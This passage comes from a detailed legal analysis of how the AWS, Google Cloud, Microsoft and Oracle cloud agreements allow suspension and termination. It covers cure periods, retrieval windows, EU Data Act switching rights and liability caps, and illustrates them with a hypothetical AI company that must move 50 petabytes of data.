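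Because of these differences, a cure period protects the customer more at Oracle than at AWS or Google. Suppose the provider accuses the example customer of a serious breach, and the customer fixes the problem on day 20. Under Oracle's agreement, the fix saves the contract. AWS or Google can accept that the customer has cured the breach and still give 30 days' notice of termination for convenience the next day, so their cure periods guarantee the customer some time but not a continuing contract.

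### Breach and the 30-day cure period

The AWS, Google and Oracle agreements and the Microsoft Customer Agreement let either party terminate if the other commits a material breach and doesn't fix it within 30 days of notice. A material breach is, roughly, one serious enough to deprive the other side of a substantial part of what it bargained for. Failing to pay for three months would normally qualify, but leaving a required notice off a website normally would not.

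Google may suspend a customer for a breach that is not material, but it can terminate for cause only if the breach is material. A customer suspended over a minor breach of the Service Specific Terms therefore has reason to dispute any attempt to treat the same breach as grounds for termination. If the customer wins, Google can still terminate for convenience, but the customer would have 30 more days to move.

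The cure period also applies when a customer wants to end the contract because of the provider's failures. The customer must give notice and wait 30 days for the provider to fix the problem, which is a long time for a service it needs every hour. AWS customers have little reason to do this, since they can leave for any reason. Oracle customers generally cannot cancel an order, so proving a material breach may be their only way to leave.

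Google's older terms allowed either party to terminate if the other ceased business or entered insolvency proceedings that were not dismissed within 90 days. Google removed termination for insolvency in October 2025, according to Google Cloud's change log. A company reorganising under court supervision is therefore safer from termination at Google than at AWS, where insolvency is a ground for suspension and can lead to termination a month later.

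### How a suspension turns into a termination

AWS can move from suspension to termination without a separate notice to cure. Under section 5.2(b)(ii), it may terminate immediately if the customer has not remedied the issue within 30 days of the suspension, even if the customer is not in breach. If AWS suspended the account because the customer's product "could" expose someone to liability, the customer has 30 days to remove that possibility and may be unable to do so without closing the product. A company in a court-supervised reorganisation also has difficulty meeting the deadline, since such cases commonly last longer than a month.

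The suspension may also prevent the customer from fixing the problem. If AWS has blocked the whole account, the customer's engineers can't log in to delete the offending files or repair the compromised machine, and Section 5.2 doesn't extend the cure period to account for this. The customer should ask in writing for limited access on the first day, say exactly what it would use the access for, and keep a copy of the request. If AWS refuses, the customer can at least argue later that AWS prevented the cure.

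The Online Subscription Agreement gives the customer 60 days after a suspension to "fully address" the reasons for it. If the customer fails, Microsoft may terminate the whole subscription, even over a problem in one part of it. This undoes much of the limit on scope described in the last section. A customer that leaves the suspension of even an unimportant test system until the next quarter therefore risks losing the whole subscription.

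Microsoft may also terminate if it suspends the customer's use more than twice in any 12-month period, even if the customer quickly resolved the problem each time. The suspensions can have different causes, and they don't have to be the customer's fault, since Microsoft may suspend use to prevent unauthorised access to the customer's data. Suppose the example customer's payment fails in February, it overlooks an infringement claim in June, and an intruder steals a password in November. If Microsoft suspends part of the service each time, it can end the subscription in November. A customer should therefore dispute an unjustified suspension in writing even after Microsoft has lifted it, since the suspension may count towards termination for another year.

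Under the Microsoft Customer Agreement, Microsoft must give 30 days' notice of a material breach before terminating for cause, even if it has already suspended the subscription.

Google and Oracle have no clause that turns a suspension into a termination after a fixed time. Each has to give notice of a material breach and allow 30 days before terminating. Either can send that notice on the day it suspends, so the practical difference from AWS can be small. The customer should check whether an email announcing a suspension is also worded as a notice of breach, because that would start the 30 days.

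### Breaches the provider considers incurable

Section 8.3(b) contains Google's September 2026 exception to its own cure period, which covers breaches that Google reasonably judges incurable. The comparison by ConductAtlas (2026) shows that only Google can use the exception. A customer must still give Google 30 days, even when Google's breach cannot be cured.

ConductAtlas's model-generated account of the October 12, 2026 revision doesn't mention this clause, so the exception is probably still in force. Anyone relying on it should read section 8.3(b) on Google's live page.

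How much the exception matters depends on what "cured" means. Many breaches of an acceptable use policy are over by the time anyone notices them. If the example customer's sales agent has emailed 100,000 strangers, the company can switch off the agent and apologise, but it can't unsend the emails. On a strict view, a breach like this is always incurable. On a more generous view, which is probably more sensible for a continuing contract, a party cures a breach by stopping it, repairing what damage it can and making a repetition unlikely. The September wording requires only that Google's determination be reasonable, so a customer would need to show that no reasonable provider could have considered the breach incurable.

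The comparison shows no change to section 8.3(a), which covers terminating a single order form and keeps the 30-day cure period. This gives a customer with a large order only limited protection, because Google could avoid the cure period by terminating the whole agreement, which also ends all order forms for the cloud platform.

AWS already had a similar power. It may terminate immediately, without suspending first, if it has the right to suspend and the issue "is not capable of being remedied". AWS's clause covers more situations than Google's, because the issue need only be a ground for suspension, such as a security risk, and not a material breach. But the clause doesn't leave it to AWS to determine whether a remedy is possible. An arbitrator could decide that question afresh, and a customer with a credible repair plan would have a fair chance of winning.

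A customer accused of a serious breach by AWS or Google should, within hours, send the provider a plan that sets out what has stopped, what the customer has repaired and how it will prevent a repetition. The plan makes it harder for Google to defend a determination that the breach could not be cured, and for AWS it is direct evidence that a cure was possible.

### Government requests and changes in the law

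AWS may terminate immediately on notice "in order to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities". As written, the clause covers government orders, which oblige the recipient to act and usually have a legal basis that a court can examine. It also covers requests, which may be an email or a telephone call from an official who has no power to compel anything. The clause doesn't require the government entity to have jurisdiction over the customer, or the request to be lawful or in writing.

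Section 1.4 of the same agreement supports this broad reading. Under that section, AWS may disclose a customer's data to a government to comply with the law or a "binding order of a governmental body", and AWS promises to tell the customer about the order unless that would be illegal. Section 5.2 doesn't include the word "binding" or a promise to tell the customer what the government asked for. An arbitrator would probably conclude that AWS worded the two sections differently on purpose. The customer's data is therefore better protected against informal government pressure than its access to the service is.

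A customer could argue that AWS has to act "in order to comply" with the request, so it can't use an official's vague complaint as an excuse for a decision it had already made. The argument is sound, but the customer would need AWS's internal records to prove it. AWS could also avoid the dispute by terminating for convenience with 30 days' notice. The government clause lets AWS end the contract faster and removes its commitment to leave the customer's data in place for 30 days.

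Google's corresponding clause, section 8.6 (section 8.5 before October 2025), is narrower. Google Cloud may terminate immediately if it reasonably believes that continuing to provide any service the customer uses would violate the law, or that the customer has violated anti-bribery or export control laws or caused Google to violate them. An official's request without a legal basis isn't enough. But Google needs only a reasonable belief, so it can terminate without waiting for a conviction or a ruling, even if it is mistaken about the law. It can also terminate the whole agreement when only one service is unlawful, for example if export rules prohibited it from renting one type of chip to the customer.

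The Microsoft Customer Agreement refers to a government "requirement or obligation", which also excludes a mere request. But its test for what such a requirement must do is generous to Microsoft. Microsoft may terminate a subscription in a country where a requirement:

- subjects it to regulation that does not apply to businesses generally
- makes it a hardship to continue offering the product without modification
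- causes it to believe that the agreement or the product may conflict with the requirement.

A law requiring cloud providers to check the identity of customers training large AI models would apply to few other businesses, so it could meet the first condition even if Microsoft could easily comply. The customer's only remedy is a refund of what it has paid in advance for the period after termination. A separate clause on trade laws lets Microsoft suspend or terminate if it reasonably believes that performing the agreement would put it at risk of sanctions.

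Suppose an official asks the example customer's provider by telephone to drop the company, without citing any law. AWS could terminate that day. To terminate for convenience, Google would have to give 30 days' notice, and Microsoft 60 days under its Customer Agreement. Microsoft's Online Subscription Agreement and Oracle's default clause contain no ground for termination in this case, so Microsoft or Oracle would have to find a breach by the customer, wait for the term to end, or risk breaching the contract itself.

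### Rights to terminate in unexpected places

AWS may also end the agreement immediately if its relationship with a partner that provides "software or other technology" for the services expires or terminates, or if the partner requires AWS to change how it provides the technology. Read literally, the clause applies even to customers that don't use the technology, and "other technology" is broad enough to include chips. AWS would have no commercial reason, however, to drop a customer over a product the customer doesn't use. The clause is still harsh on customers that do use the product, because it sits under the heading "Termination for Cause". A customer that has done nothing wrong therefore loses the same commitment on data as one that has committed fraud.

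If a third party alleges that AWS's services infringe that party's rights, AWS may also terminate the affected part of the services "or this Agreement" (section 7.2(d)), even if it could replace the technology. Google may terminate only the affected services, and only if it doesn't consider it commercially reasonable to license, modify or replace them. It then refunds unused prepaid fees if the customer asks. Microsoft's Online Subscription Agreement has similar terms but doesn't require the customer to request the refund.

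Google also terminates the accounts of repeat copyright infringers "in appropriate circumstances" (section 3.5). US law requires this of providers that want protection from liability for their customers' infringements. The terms don't specify how many infringements make a customer a repeat infringer. A company that hosts other people's uploads should keep records of how it answered each complaint.

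Google may stop providing services to a project on 30 days' notice if, for 60 days, the project has incurred no fees and either the customer has not opened the console or the project has had no network activity. A company that keeps an unused Google project as a fallback, in case another provider cuts it off, could therefore lose it. The company can prevent this by storing a small amount of data that incurs a charge, but logging in occasionally isn't enough, because Google could still act on the lack of network activity.

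### What the customer owes after termination

A customer that loses the service may still have to pay for it. If the example customer has promised to spend $60 million a year for three years and the contract ends after the first year, it may still owe the remaining $120 million.

Oracle's agreement protects the customer best against termination for convenience, but it also has the clearest and most expensive rule on customer default. If Oracle terminates because of the customer's default, it can claim all sums remaining on the order. The customer would owe the $120 million for computing it will never receive. The default could begin with a single $5 million invoice that the customer failed to pay within 30 days of Oracle's notice. A court might refuse to enforce the full amount if it considered the sum a penalty, since Oracle would save the cost of providing the service and could rent the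 capacity to someone else. The customer shouldn't rely on a court doing so.

At Google the result depends on who ends the contract. Section 8.5 lets the customer terminate for convenience "subject to any financial commitments" in an order form or addendum. Redress Compliance's *Google's standard terms already grant you termination for convenience, then void it* (2026) interprets this to mean that the agreement ends but the commitment survives. Redress Compliance advises buyers on these contracts, so it has some interest in making the standard terms look bad, but its interpretation fits the wording. A customer that left after the first year would probably owe the remaining $120 million.

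The terms are less clear when Google ends the contract. All fees "owed" fall due with the final bill (section 8.7), and the duty to pay fees is non-cancellable (section 2.1), but neither section settles whether money the customer has promised to spend in future is already owed. The order form or addendum may settle it. If not, a customer whose contract Google ended for convenience has a good argument that it doesn't owe the money, because courts are reluctant to let a party prevent the other from performing and then charge it for failing to perform. That argument is much weaker if Google terminated because of the customer's breach.

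Under section 8.8, which Google Cloud added in October 2025, termination doesn't oblige Google to refund any fees unless the agreement expressly says so or the law requires it. The section makes no exception for when Google terminates for convenience. A customer that pays a year in advance therefore risks losing its payment for the unused months, a risk that a customer paying monthly avoids. A customer that Google has required to buy credits in advance runs a similar risk, unless the separate terms for those credits provide for a refund.

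Under AWS's Customer Agreement, the customer owes the fees it has "incurred" up to the termination date, and any it incurs while retrieving its data afterwards. A customer that pays only for what it uses would owe its last bill and little else, though it couldn't deduct its own losses from that bill. It is less clear what a customer would owe on a commitment. The agreement doesn't replace earlier promises to buy services such as Reserved Instances, which are machines discounted in return for a fixed-term commitment. AWS could argue that the customer incurred the whole price when it committed, and the customer could answer that it incurs each month's charge as the month passes. The customer should check the Service Terms for the rules of its particular discount.

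Under Microsoft's Online Subscription Agreement, a customer that ends an Azure subscription of more than one month within the first 30 days pays only for those 30 days. A customer that ends it later must also pay for the rest of the term. On a one-year subscription costing $60 million, leaving on day 30 would cost about $4.9 million, and leaving a day later would cost the full $60 million. The rule applies "if you terminate", and section 3 has no equivalent for when Microsoft terminates. A customer whose subscription Microsoft has ended can argue that the omission frees it from later payments, but a customer that has already paid for the year would have to sue to get anything back.

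Under the Microsoft Customer Agreement, a customer must pay all unpaid invoices immediately after a termination for cause, and pay for metered usage as soon as Microsoft bills for it. The agreement provides a credit for subscription fees covering the period after termination only if Microsoft was the party in breach. If Microsoft terminates without cause, the subscriptions continue and the customer keeps paying for them.

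### The termination clauses compared

| Agreement | Without a reason | After a breach | At once, or following a suspension | Government action | Committed spend after termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, June 1, 2026 | 30 days' notice | 30 days to cure a material breach | At once if the issue cannot be remedied or a technology partner leaves; after 30 days of unresolved suspension | At once, to comply with the law or a request | Fees incurred; the effect on earlier purchase commitments is debatable |
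| Google Cloud, October 13, 2025, with the September 2026 change | 30 days' notice, cloud platform and support only | 30 days to cure a material breach | At once if Google reasonably determines that a material breach is incurable | At once, on a reasonable belief that the law prohibits a service | Survives if the customer leaves for convenience; otherwise depends on the order form; no general refund |
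| Microsoft Online Subscription Agreement, March 2019 | Free, trial and similar offers only | Through suspension | After 60 days of unresolved suspension, or on the third suspension in 12 months | No separate ground in section 3 | Rest of the term if the customer leaves after 30 days; no stated rule if Microsoft terminates |
| Microsoft Customer Agreement, undated (Irish law) | 60 days' notice; subscriptions finish their current period | 30 days to cure a material breach | No fixed escalation from suspension | When a government requirement burdens Microsoft or may conflict with the product; trade-law risk | Unpaid invoices and usage; credit for later fees if Microsoft was in breach |
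| Oracle, June 2023 (Bahamas) | No right during an order | 30 days to cure a material breach | No fixed escalation from suspension | No separate ground in section 9.4 | All sums remaining on the order if the customer defaults |

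## Working out how long the customer has to leave

A customer's time to leave consists of the notice period, when its systems normally keep running, and the retrieval period, when it can often only copy out its data. Some providers promise no retrieval period after a breach.

### AWS's 30 days and its possible 90

After a termination for convenience, AWS leaves the customer's content in place for 30 days but allows retrieval only if the customer has paid everything due (section 5.3(b)). If the example customer is still withholding $300,000 over a disputed bill, AWS can refuse access to all 50 petabytes. AWS also charges its normal rates during the 30 days, so new bills may fall due before the customer has finished copying its content.

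AWS does not commit to the 30 days when it terminates for cause or on any other ground in section 5.2(b). The customer still has 30 days if it ends the contract itself, including because of a breach by AWS.

AWS's data processing addendum, a contract about how AWS handles personal data, appears to allow more time. The wording collected in Law Insider's *Common use of Return or Deletion of Customer Data Clause in Contracts* lets the customer retrieve its data for 90 days after termination. Section 1.14.1 of AWS's Service Terms makes the addendum part of those terms, which prevail over the Customer Agreement. A customer can therefore argue that it has 90 days, not 30.

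The argument works for only some of the data. In the addendum for its separate European Sovereign Cloud, AWS (2025) defines "Customer Data" as the personal data that the customer uploads. A database of shoppers would qualify, but engineering drawings and the weights of an AI model (the numbers that training produces) mostly would not. The 90 days are also "subject to the terms and conditions set out in the Agreement", so AWS can probably still insist on payment first. The wording in Law Insider also removes the right if retrieval "could subject AWS or its Affiliates to liability". Possible liability is one of AWS's grounds for suspension too, so a customer suspended on this ground may also lose the 90 days.

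Which document prevails probably depends on why the contract ended. After a termination for convenience, the customer has the better case, because reading "subject to" as reducing the 90 days to 30 would leave the number 90 with no effect. AWS has the better case after a termination for cause, because the Customer Agreement then immediately ends all the customer's rights except those in a few surviving clauses. The agreement's retrieval right is excluded in that situation, and under the addendum's own terms, the agreement prevails. European data protection law helps the customer a little here, because it requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to delete or return it, as the customer chooses, when the service ends. The example customer should still plan on 30 days after a termination for convenience and none after a termination for cause.

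### Microsoft, Google and Oracle

Microsoft has the longest ordinary retrieval period. Under its data protection addendum, it keeps the customer's data in a limited-function account for 90 days after a subscription ends so that the customer can extract it. Microsoft then deletes the data within the next 90 days.

Under the Online Subscription Agreement, Microsoft may delete a customer's data "without any retention period" if it terminates because a suspension has gone unresolved for 60 days (section 3(c)). The agreement ranks above the service terms, so the customer can't assume it would still get the usual 90 days. It should check whether the data protection addendum it accepted has its own precedence clause. Microsoft's right to delete immediately doesn't apply when it terminates for a third suspension within 12 months, so the customer should still get the 90 days in that case. Customers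 with free or trial subscriptions may get no retention period.

Google ends the customer's access when the agreement ends, and its retrieval rules differ from the other providers'. Under section 6.2 of Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, a customer that wants to keep its data must have Google return it during the term. When the term ends, Google treats the customer as having told it to delete everything. Google waits for a recovery period of "up to 30 days" and then has at most 180 more days to finish deleting, so some data could remain on its disks for about seven months. The customer has no stated right to copy data during that time. The words "up to" also allow Google to set a shorter recovery period.

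But the same addendum gives a suspended customer an argument that it may still export its data. The addendum's definition of the term includes any period in which Google has suspended the services, and in section 9.1 Google Cloud promises to let the customer export its data "during the Term". It ranks first among Google's contract documents and covers the customer's data whether or not it is personal. Google's best answer is that it promised export only "in a manner consistent with the functionality of the Services", and a suspended service has no functionality. But then the definition would have little reason to mention suspension, at least for the export right. The customer's reading seems somewhat better, though persuading Google might take weeks. A customer should quote the definition and section 9.1 in its first letter after a suspension.

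Oracle commits to making the customer's content available in a structured, machine-readable format, or keeping the system accessible, for 60 days after the end of the "Services Period" (Oracle, 2026, section 6.1). It then deletes the content. For trials and pilots, the period is 30 days. These terms are in version 3.11 of Oracle's Hosting and Delivery Policies, dated February 2026. Oracle's list of changes for version 3.12, which took effect in May 2026, shows amendments only to its support policy, so the retrieval terms were unchanged at that date. Oracle updates these policies twice a year, so customers should check for a newer version.

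It is less clear whether the 60 days apply when Oracle terminates because of the customer's default. Section 6.1 has no exception for default and, unlike AWS's agreement, doesn't require the customer to have paid its bills. However, the overview of the same policies makes Oracle's delivery of its services conditional on the customer meeting its obligations. Oracle could also argue that the "Services Period" means the full period in the order, even if Oracle terminates early. The 60 days might then begin two years after the customer lost the service, which makes little commercial sense. An arbitrator would more likely decide that the period ended and the 60 days began at termination. The customer can avoid the dispute by having Oracle confirm this in the order.

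The customer also needs to check that its Oracle orders end on the same date, because some Oracle applications store their data in a separate Oracle storage or database service. Oracle makes the customer responsible for either keeping that service's order active until the application's order ends or backing up the data beforehand.

### How long the copying takes

Network speeds are in bits per second and storage is in bytes, each of which is eight bits. The example customer's 50 petabytes are 50 million gigabytes, or 400 million gigabits. A fast dedicated line carries 100 gigabits a second:

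400 million gigabits ÷ 100 gigabits a second = 4 million seconds, or about 46 days.

No line runs at full speed for 46 days, because copying programs stop and restart, millions of small files move more slowly than a few large ones, and the receiving system may be slower than the line. At 70 per cent of full speed, the copy takes 66 days. At that rate, the customer would move about 23 petabytes in 30 days, less than half of its data.

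Copying time falls in proportion to the number of lines. At 70 per cent of full speed, two lines need 33 days and three need 22. But the customer must have the lines ready, and somewhere to store 50 petabytes. With a single line, it loses about 5 petabytes of copying for each week it spends arranging these or leaves the termination notice unread.

Moving data out can also be expensive. At an assumed price of five cents a gigabyte, the example customer would pay $2.5 million. AWS began offering free transfer credits to departing customers in March 2024. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), a customer needs approval from AWS's support staff, and the credits then last for 60 days. Google's free switching programme also lasts 60 days. The UK competition authority recorded in *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes* that Google considered this long enough to cover the different timelines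 in the EU Data Act. The example customer, with one line running at 70 per cent, would miss either deadline by about six days. These programmes are for customers that have decided to leave, and a customer whose contract the provider has ended for cause may have trouble getting approval.

### If the provider ends the contract for convenience

Suppose the example customer receives notice on Monday, March 1, 2027, and starts copying its data the same day over one existing line that runs at 70 per cent of 100 gigabits a second. It would finish on May 6.

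In the table below, the Microsoft row assumes the Irish-law version of the Microsoft Customer Agreement and a monthly subscription whose current period ends on April 30. Oracle has no right to terminate for convenience, so its row assumes that an order expires on March 31 and that Oracle tells the customer on March 1 that it won't renew.

| Provider | Systems stop running | Last day to copy data | Days from notice | Data out by then | Deletion |
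|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | March 31 | April 30, if the customer has paid all its bills | 60 | 45 petabytes | After the account closes, according to the technical documentation |
| Google Cloud | March 31 | March 31 | 30 | 23 petabytes | By October 27 at the latest |
| Microsoft | April 30 | July 29 | 150 | All 50 | By October 27 |
| Oracle | March 31 | May 30 | 90 | All 50 | After May 30 |

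The AWS customer almost has enough time, and a second line would solve its problem. If its argument for 90 days of retrieval succeeds, it can copy personal data until June 29. The Google customer needs three lines and has about eight days to set them up. Few companies could order and install private lines that quickly, so a customer with this much data at Google needs the capacity, or a second copy of the data, before it receives any notice.

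A Microsoft customer with a one-year subscription would have even more time. If the year began on January 1, 2027, the service would continue until December 31 and the 90 days would end on March 30, 2028. The Oracle customer has enough time in this example only because Oracle warned it a month ahead. If the customer discovered on March 31 that it had no renewal, it would have 60 days, and would still have about 5 petabytes to transfer when they ended.

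### If the customer can't resolve an alleged violation

Now suppose that on March 1 the provider accuses the example customer of a serious violation that the customer can't fix, perhaps because doing so would mean closing its main product. The provider suspends as soon as the contract allows and gives any notice of breach the same day. The Microsoft row uses the Online Subscription Agreement because that agreement has the exception on deletion.

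| Provider | What can happen | Copying time the provider has promised | What the customer could argue for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Suspension on March 1; termination on March 31, or on March 1 if no remedy is possible | None | Personal data until June 29, on a weak argument |
| Google Cloud | Suspension on March 1 or 2; termination on March 31, or on March 1 if Google reasonably considers the breach incurable | At most 24 hours before suspension | Export during the suspension, until March 31 |
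| Microsoft | Suspension of the affected part on March 1; termination and deletion after April 30 | Until April 30, for the unaffected parts | The ordinary 90 days, until July 29 |
| Oracle | Suspension on March 1; termination on March 31 | Until March 31 | A further 60 days, until May 30 |

In the worst case, an AWS or Google customer loses its systems and its data on the same day. The exception for incurable breaches that ConductAtlas found in Google's September 2026 terms made this more likely at Google. Neither provider has to delete the data immediately, and a customer with a good relationship might negotiate access. But it would have no clear contractual right to that access, and its own customers would probably be leaving during the negotiations.

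Microsoft's limit on the scope of suspensions matters more here than any retrieval clause. If the violation concerns one product, the customer's other systems should stay open for 60 days, and it can copy about 45 petabytes from them if it starts on the first day. If it spends seven weeks arguing about the violation first, it will have time to copy only about 8 petabytes before Microsoft may delete the rest.

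The Oracle customer can begin copying during the suspension, and would have all its data by May 6 if the 60 days apply after a default. If they don't, it would have copied only 23 petabytes by the time it has to leave. Both estimates assume that Oracle provides access fast enough to use the line's full capacity, which it hasn't promised.

Because the agreement may promise no time to leave, the customer should decide beforehand which data it can't do without. If the essential records are 1 per cent of the total, they come to 500 terabytes, which one line can copy in about 16 hours. The customer can then keep the copy elsewhere and up to date at modest cost. It must also keep the encryption keys outside the provider's systems, because it couldn't read the copy without them.

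### Replacing the computers

For many AI companies, copying a model is easier than finding somewhere else to run it. A 2-terabyte set of model weights is 16,000 gigabits, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line moves in 160 seconds, or in less than four minutes at 70 per cent of full speed. A company could copy its most valuable asset within the 24 hours that Google sometimes allows and still be out of business the next morning because it had nowhere to run the model.

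Retrieval periods are meant for fetching data, so they don't give the customer more time to find new machines. AWS and Google can stop the customer's machines 30 days after a notice of termination for convenience. The customer's deadline for finding new machines is therefore the date in the second column of the first table, which at Microsoft is 90 days before the deadline for retrieving data. Oracle explicitly bars users of trials and pilots from running production work during the retrieval period. A paying customer should assume that Oracle would apply the same restriction during the 60-day retrieval period.

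An ordinary company can usually rent standard machines from another provider within days, but rewriting software built around one provider's database may take months. A company that needs thousands of specialised AI chips in one place may find that other customers have already reserved them. Getting such capacity (discussed later for the largest AI developers) can take far longer than any notice or retrieval period in the standard agreements.

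### What the EU Data Act adds

Customers in the European Union have switching rights by law under the EU Data Act, and providers must include these rights in their contracts. The Act's switching rules took effect on September 12, 2025, as Chan, Smallwood and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Mills & Reeve, explain. AWS includes the rights through an addendum that applies whenever the Act covers the customer's use, and Google Cloud added a section of EU Data Act Terms on September 9, 2025.

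The law firm Taylor Wessing sets out three periods:

- The provider may require no more than two months' notice of a switch.
- A transitional period follows, in which the customer moves. It lasts at most 30 days unless one of the parties needs longer.
- The customer then has at least 30 days to retrieve any remaining data.

Both parties can extend the transition. A provider that can't technically meet the deadline may take up to seven months but must keep the service running meanwhile, according to Hogan Lovells, another law firm. The customer may extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate. This right is valuable to a customer with 50 petabytes, because it can base the extension on how long it calculates the transfer will take.

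If the example customer were in the EU and asked to switch on March 1, 2027, a full two months' notice would end on May 1. The transition would last until May 31 and the retrieval period until at least June 30. The customer would have four months, almost twice what it needs with one line at 70 per cent. A shorter notice period in the contract would give it less time, but it could make up the difference by extending the transition. From January 12, 2027, the Act forbids providers to charge for switching, including for data transfer.

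The legal publisher Mondaq describes the result as a right to terminate for convenience, even during a fixed term. This matters most to Oracle's customers, who otherwise generally can't cancel an order. A customer that leaves early may still owe the money it committed to spend, so it's worth checking the order for early termination charges.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the rules for custom-made services and for smaller providers, under contracts made on or before September 12, 2025. The proposal, part of the Digital Omnibus package, left rented infrastructure such as machines and storage under the existing rules. The example customer would therefore lose little, but should check the current text of the Act before relying on a particular period.

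AWS offers something similar in the UK, under an addendum that automatically covers UK-based customers. Once AWS confirms that a request qualifies as a switch, it provides defined switching timelines, continued service during the move and free credits for transferring data out.

The EU rules mainly help a customer that chooses to leave. Hogan Lovells explain that the periods run from the customer's written request, so a provider's decision to terminate doesn't start them. The software company Contentful (2025) takes the same approach in its addendum on the Act, under which the customer gives notice that it wants to move to another provider, move to its own computers or have its data erased. The Act's retrieval period therefore doesn't clearly apply to a customer whose agreement AWS terminates for cause.

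A customer that has received 30 days' notice of termination for convenience is in a better position, because it still has a contract and can ask to switch the same day. It could argue that the provider must now complete the transition and keep the service running, since otherwise any provider could defeat the right to switch by terminating first. The provider would answer that the Act regulates how customers leave and doesn't forbid a provider to end a contract on agreed notice. The customer's argument is plausible but may fail. The customer loses almost nothing by making it, though, and a provider might prefer to grant another month or two rather than defend its position before a European regulator.

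A suspended customer can make the same request, but the provider only has to maintain service during a switch "as contractually agreed", in Hogan Lovells' summary, and the contract allows the suspension. The request might still help the customer obtain its data. A customer that foresees a dispute it may not be able to resolve should ask to switch before the provider suspends service.

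## Judging what a cut-off customer could win in court or arbitration

A customer that believes its provider wrongly cut it off can claim compensation or ask for an order restoring the service. The standard agreements exclude most compensation, so the order is usually worth more. But the customer needs the order within days, and courts and arbitrators may take longer.

### What the agreements exclude and cap

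An exclusion removes a type of loss from the claim, while a cap limits the total of what remains. Section 9.1 of AWS's Customer Agreement excludes indirect losses, lost profits, revenues and customers, the value of the customer's content, and liability for the services being unavailable. The section lists lost revenue separately from indirect losses, so a customer can't recover it by proving that the suspension directly caused it. Microsoft and Google also exclude lost revenue, whether direct or indirect.

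AWS caps any remaining liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services that caused it (section 9.2). If the dispute concerns a single database that costs the example customer $3 million a year, AWS can argue that the cap is $3 million, not $60 million. A customer that joined two months ago has a cap of two months' payments.

Microsoft's Online Subscription Agreement has a similar cap for each service, but it counts only payments made "under this agreement". Because each renewal starts a new agreement, Microsoft could argue that the cap for pay-as-you-go customers is a month's payments or less. A court might well reject this reading, because the clause's reference to 12 months would have no effect for those customers.

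In its October 2025 terms, Google (2026) bases its liability cap on 12 months' fees for the whole cloud platform, so the example customer's full $60 million would count. ConductAtlas's comparison shows no change to this clause in the September 2, 2026 version. Oracle's cloud agreements usually exclude lost revenue and profits too, and cap other damages at 12 months' payments for the services concerned. Customers should check the clause in their own country's version.

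| | AWS, June 1, 2026 | Microsoft Online Subscription Agreement, March 2019 | Google Cloud, October 13, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue and profits | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Other losses excluded by name | Value of content; unavailability; lost customers, opportunities and goodwill | Business interruption; loss of business information | Lost savings and goodwill |
| Cap | 12 months' payments for the services concerned | 12 months' payments for the service concerned, and never more than the customer paid for it during the subscription | 12 months' fees for the cloud platform |
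| Main exceptions to the limits | Payments under the indemnity section; liability the law doesn't allow AWS to limit | Defence of third-party claims; violation of intellectual property rights | Fraud; indemnities; infringement of intellectual property; liability the law doesn't allow Google to limit |

The exclusions differ most when the provider has destroyed data. Suppose a provider wrongly deletes the only copy of a model that cost $40 million to train. AWS excludes liability for the value of content, and Microsoft would probably argue that the model is "business information", the loss of which it also excludes. Google has no such exclusion, so the customer could claim the cost of training it again as a direct loss, within the $60 million cap.

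The AWS and Google limits apply to both sides, but a customer cannot use them to reduce its bill. A customer could therefore owe $120 million on a commitment while its own claim is capped at $60 million.

### What ten days of wrongful suspension would be worth

Suppose a provider suspends the example customer for ten days without any right to do so, and the customer loses $25 million in revenue. It also spends $2 million on emergency machines elsewhere and $400,000 on overtime. The $60 million cap is more than twice the total, so the customer might expect to recover everything. But the exclusion removes the $25 million before the cap applies:

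- Total loss: $27.4 million
- Less excluded revenue: $25 million
- Left to claim: $2.4 million, or about 9 per cent of the loss.

A cap of $600 million would produce the same result. A customer negotiating this clause therefore gains more from changing the exclusion than from raising the cap. Even without the exclusion, the customer would recover its lost profit, not lost revenue. If it saved $5 million in costs while offline, its claim would be for $20 million.

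A Google customer has a reasonable claim to the $2.4 million. If Google charged for the ten days, the customer could also ask for about $1.6 million in fees back. Microsoft might argue that the suspension was just downtime, for which the only remedy is the compensation in its service level agreement. The customer would reply that it is suing over Microsoft's breach of the suspension clause, which is a separate promise.

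AWS could argue that the exclusion for unavailability bars even the $2.4 million claim. The customer would respond that "unavailability" means outages, since the same clause preserves service credits, which compensate for outages. The customer could also argue that a broader reading would let AWS break its main promise without paying anything. AWS could point to section 4.2, which denies service credits during a suspension and so seems to treat suspension as a kind of unavailability. The customer's reading is somewhat better, but it would be unwise to budget for the money.

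### When the limits stop applying

For AWS customers in the European Union, section 11.15(e) prevents the exclusions and the cap from limiting either party's liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The customer has to show more than that AWS meant to suspend it, because every suspension is deliberate. If AWS confused the example customer with another company and kept the account blocked for nine days after receiving proof of the mistake, the customer would have a fairly strong case for gross negligence and could claim its lost profit.

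A UK customer contracts with the same Luxembourg company but doesn't get this exception, because the UK is outside the EU. It would have to argue that Luxembourg law itself prevents AWS from limiting its liability for serious fault. AWS's Japanese terms have a weaker exception. If the cap would be against public policy, it rises only by the minimum needed to make it lawful.

California law, which usually governs Google's terms, doesn't let a party exempt itself from liability for wilful injury. In New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products (2025), the California Supreme Court held that this rule also invalidates clauses that only limit damages for such an injury. But the court allowed parties to limit damages for a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one. To avoid Google's damages limits, a customer therefore has to show that Google also broke a duty independent of the contract,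 for instance by committing fraud. If the customer's only complaint is that Google had no contractual ground to suspend it, the limits still apply.

### Where the dispute goes and how fast an order can come

AWS's US customers must take disputes other than small claims to binding arbitration under the commercial rules of the American Arbitration Association (section 11.5(a)). They may also sue to stop misuse of intellectual property. Arbitration has no judge or jury, customers can't join a class action, and courts have little power to review the arbitrator's decision. The arbitrator can order AWS to restore service, as a court could, but must follow the agreement, including its limits on compensation.

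Before starting arbitration, the customer must send AWS's registered agent in Tumwater, Washington, a letter describing its claim. The agreement sets no waiting period after the letter, so the customer can send it by courier and file its claim soon afterwards. Under the AAA's 2022 commercial rules, a party can ask for an emergency arbitrator before the main case begins. The AAA appoints one within one business day, and the arbitrator then has two business days to set a timetable. A decision could therefore come within a week or two, though the rules don't guarantee this.

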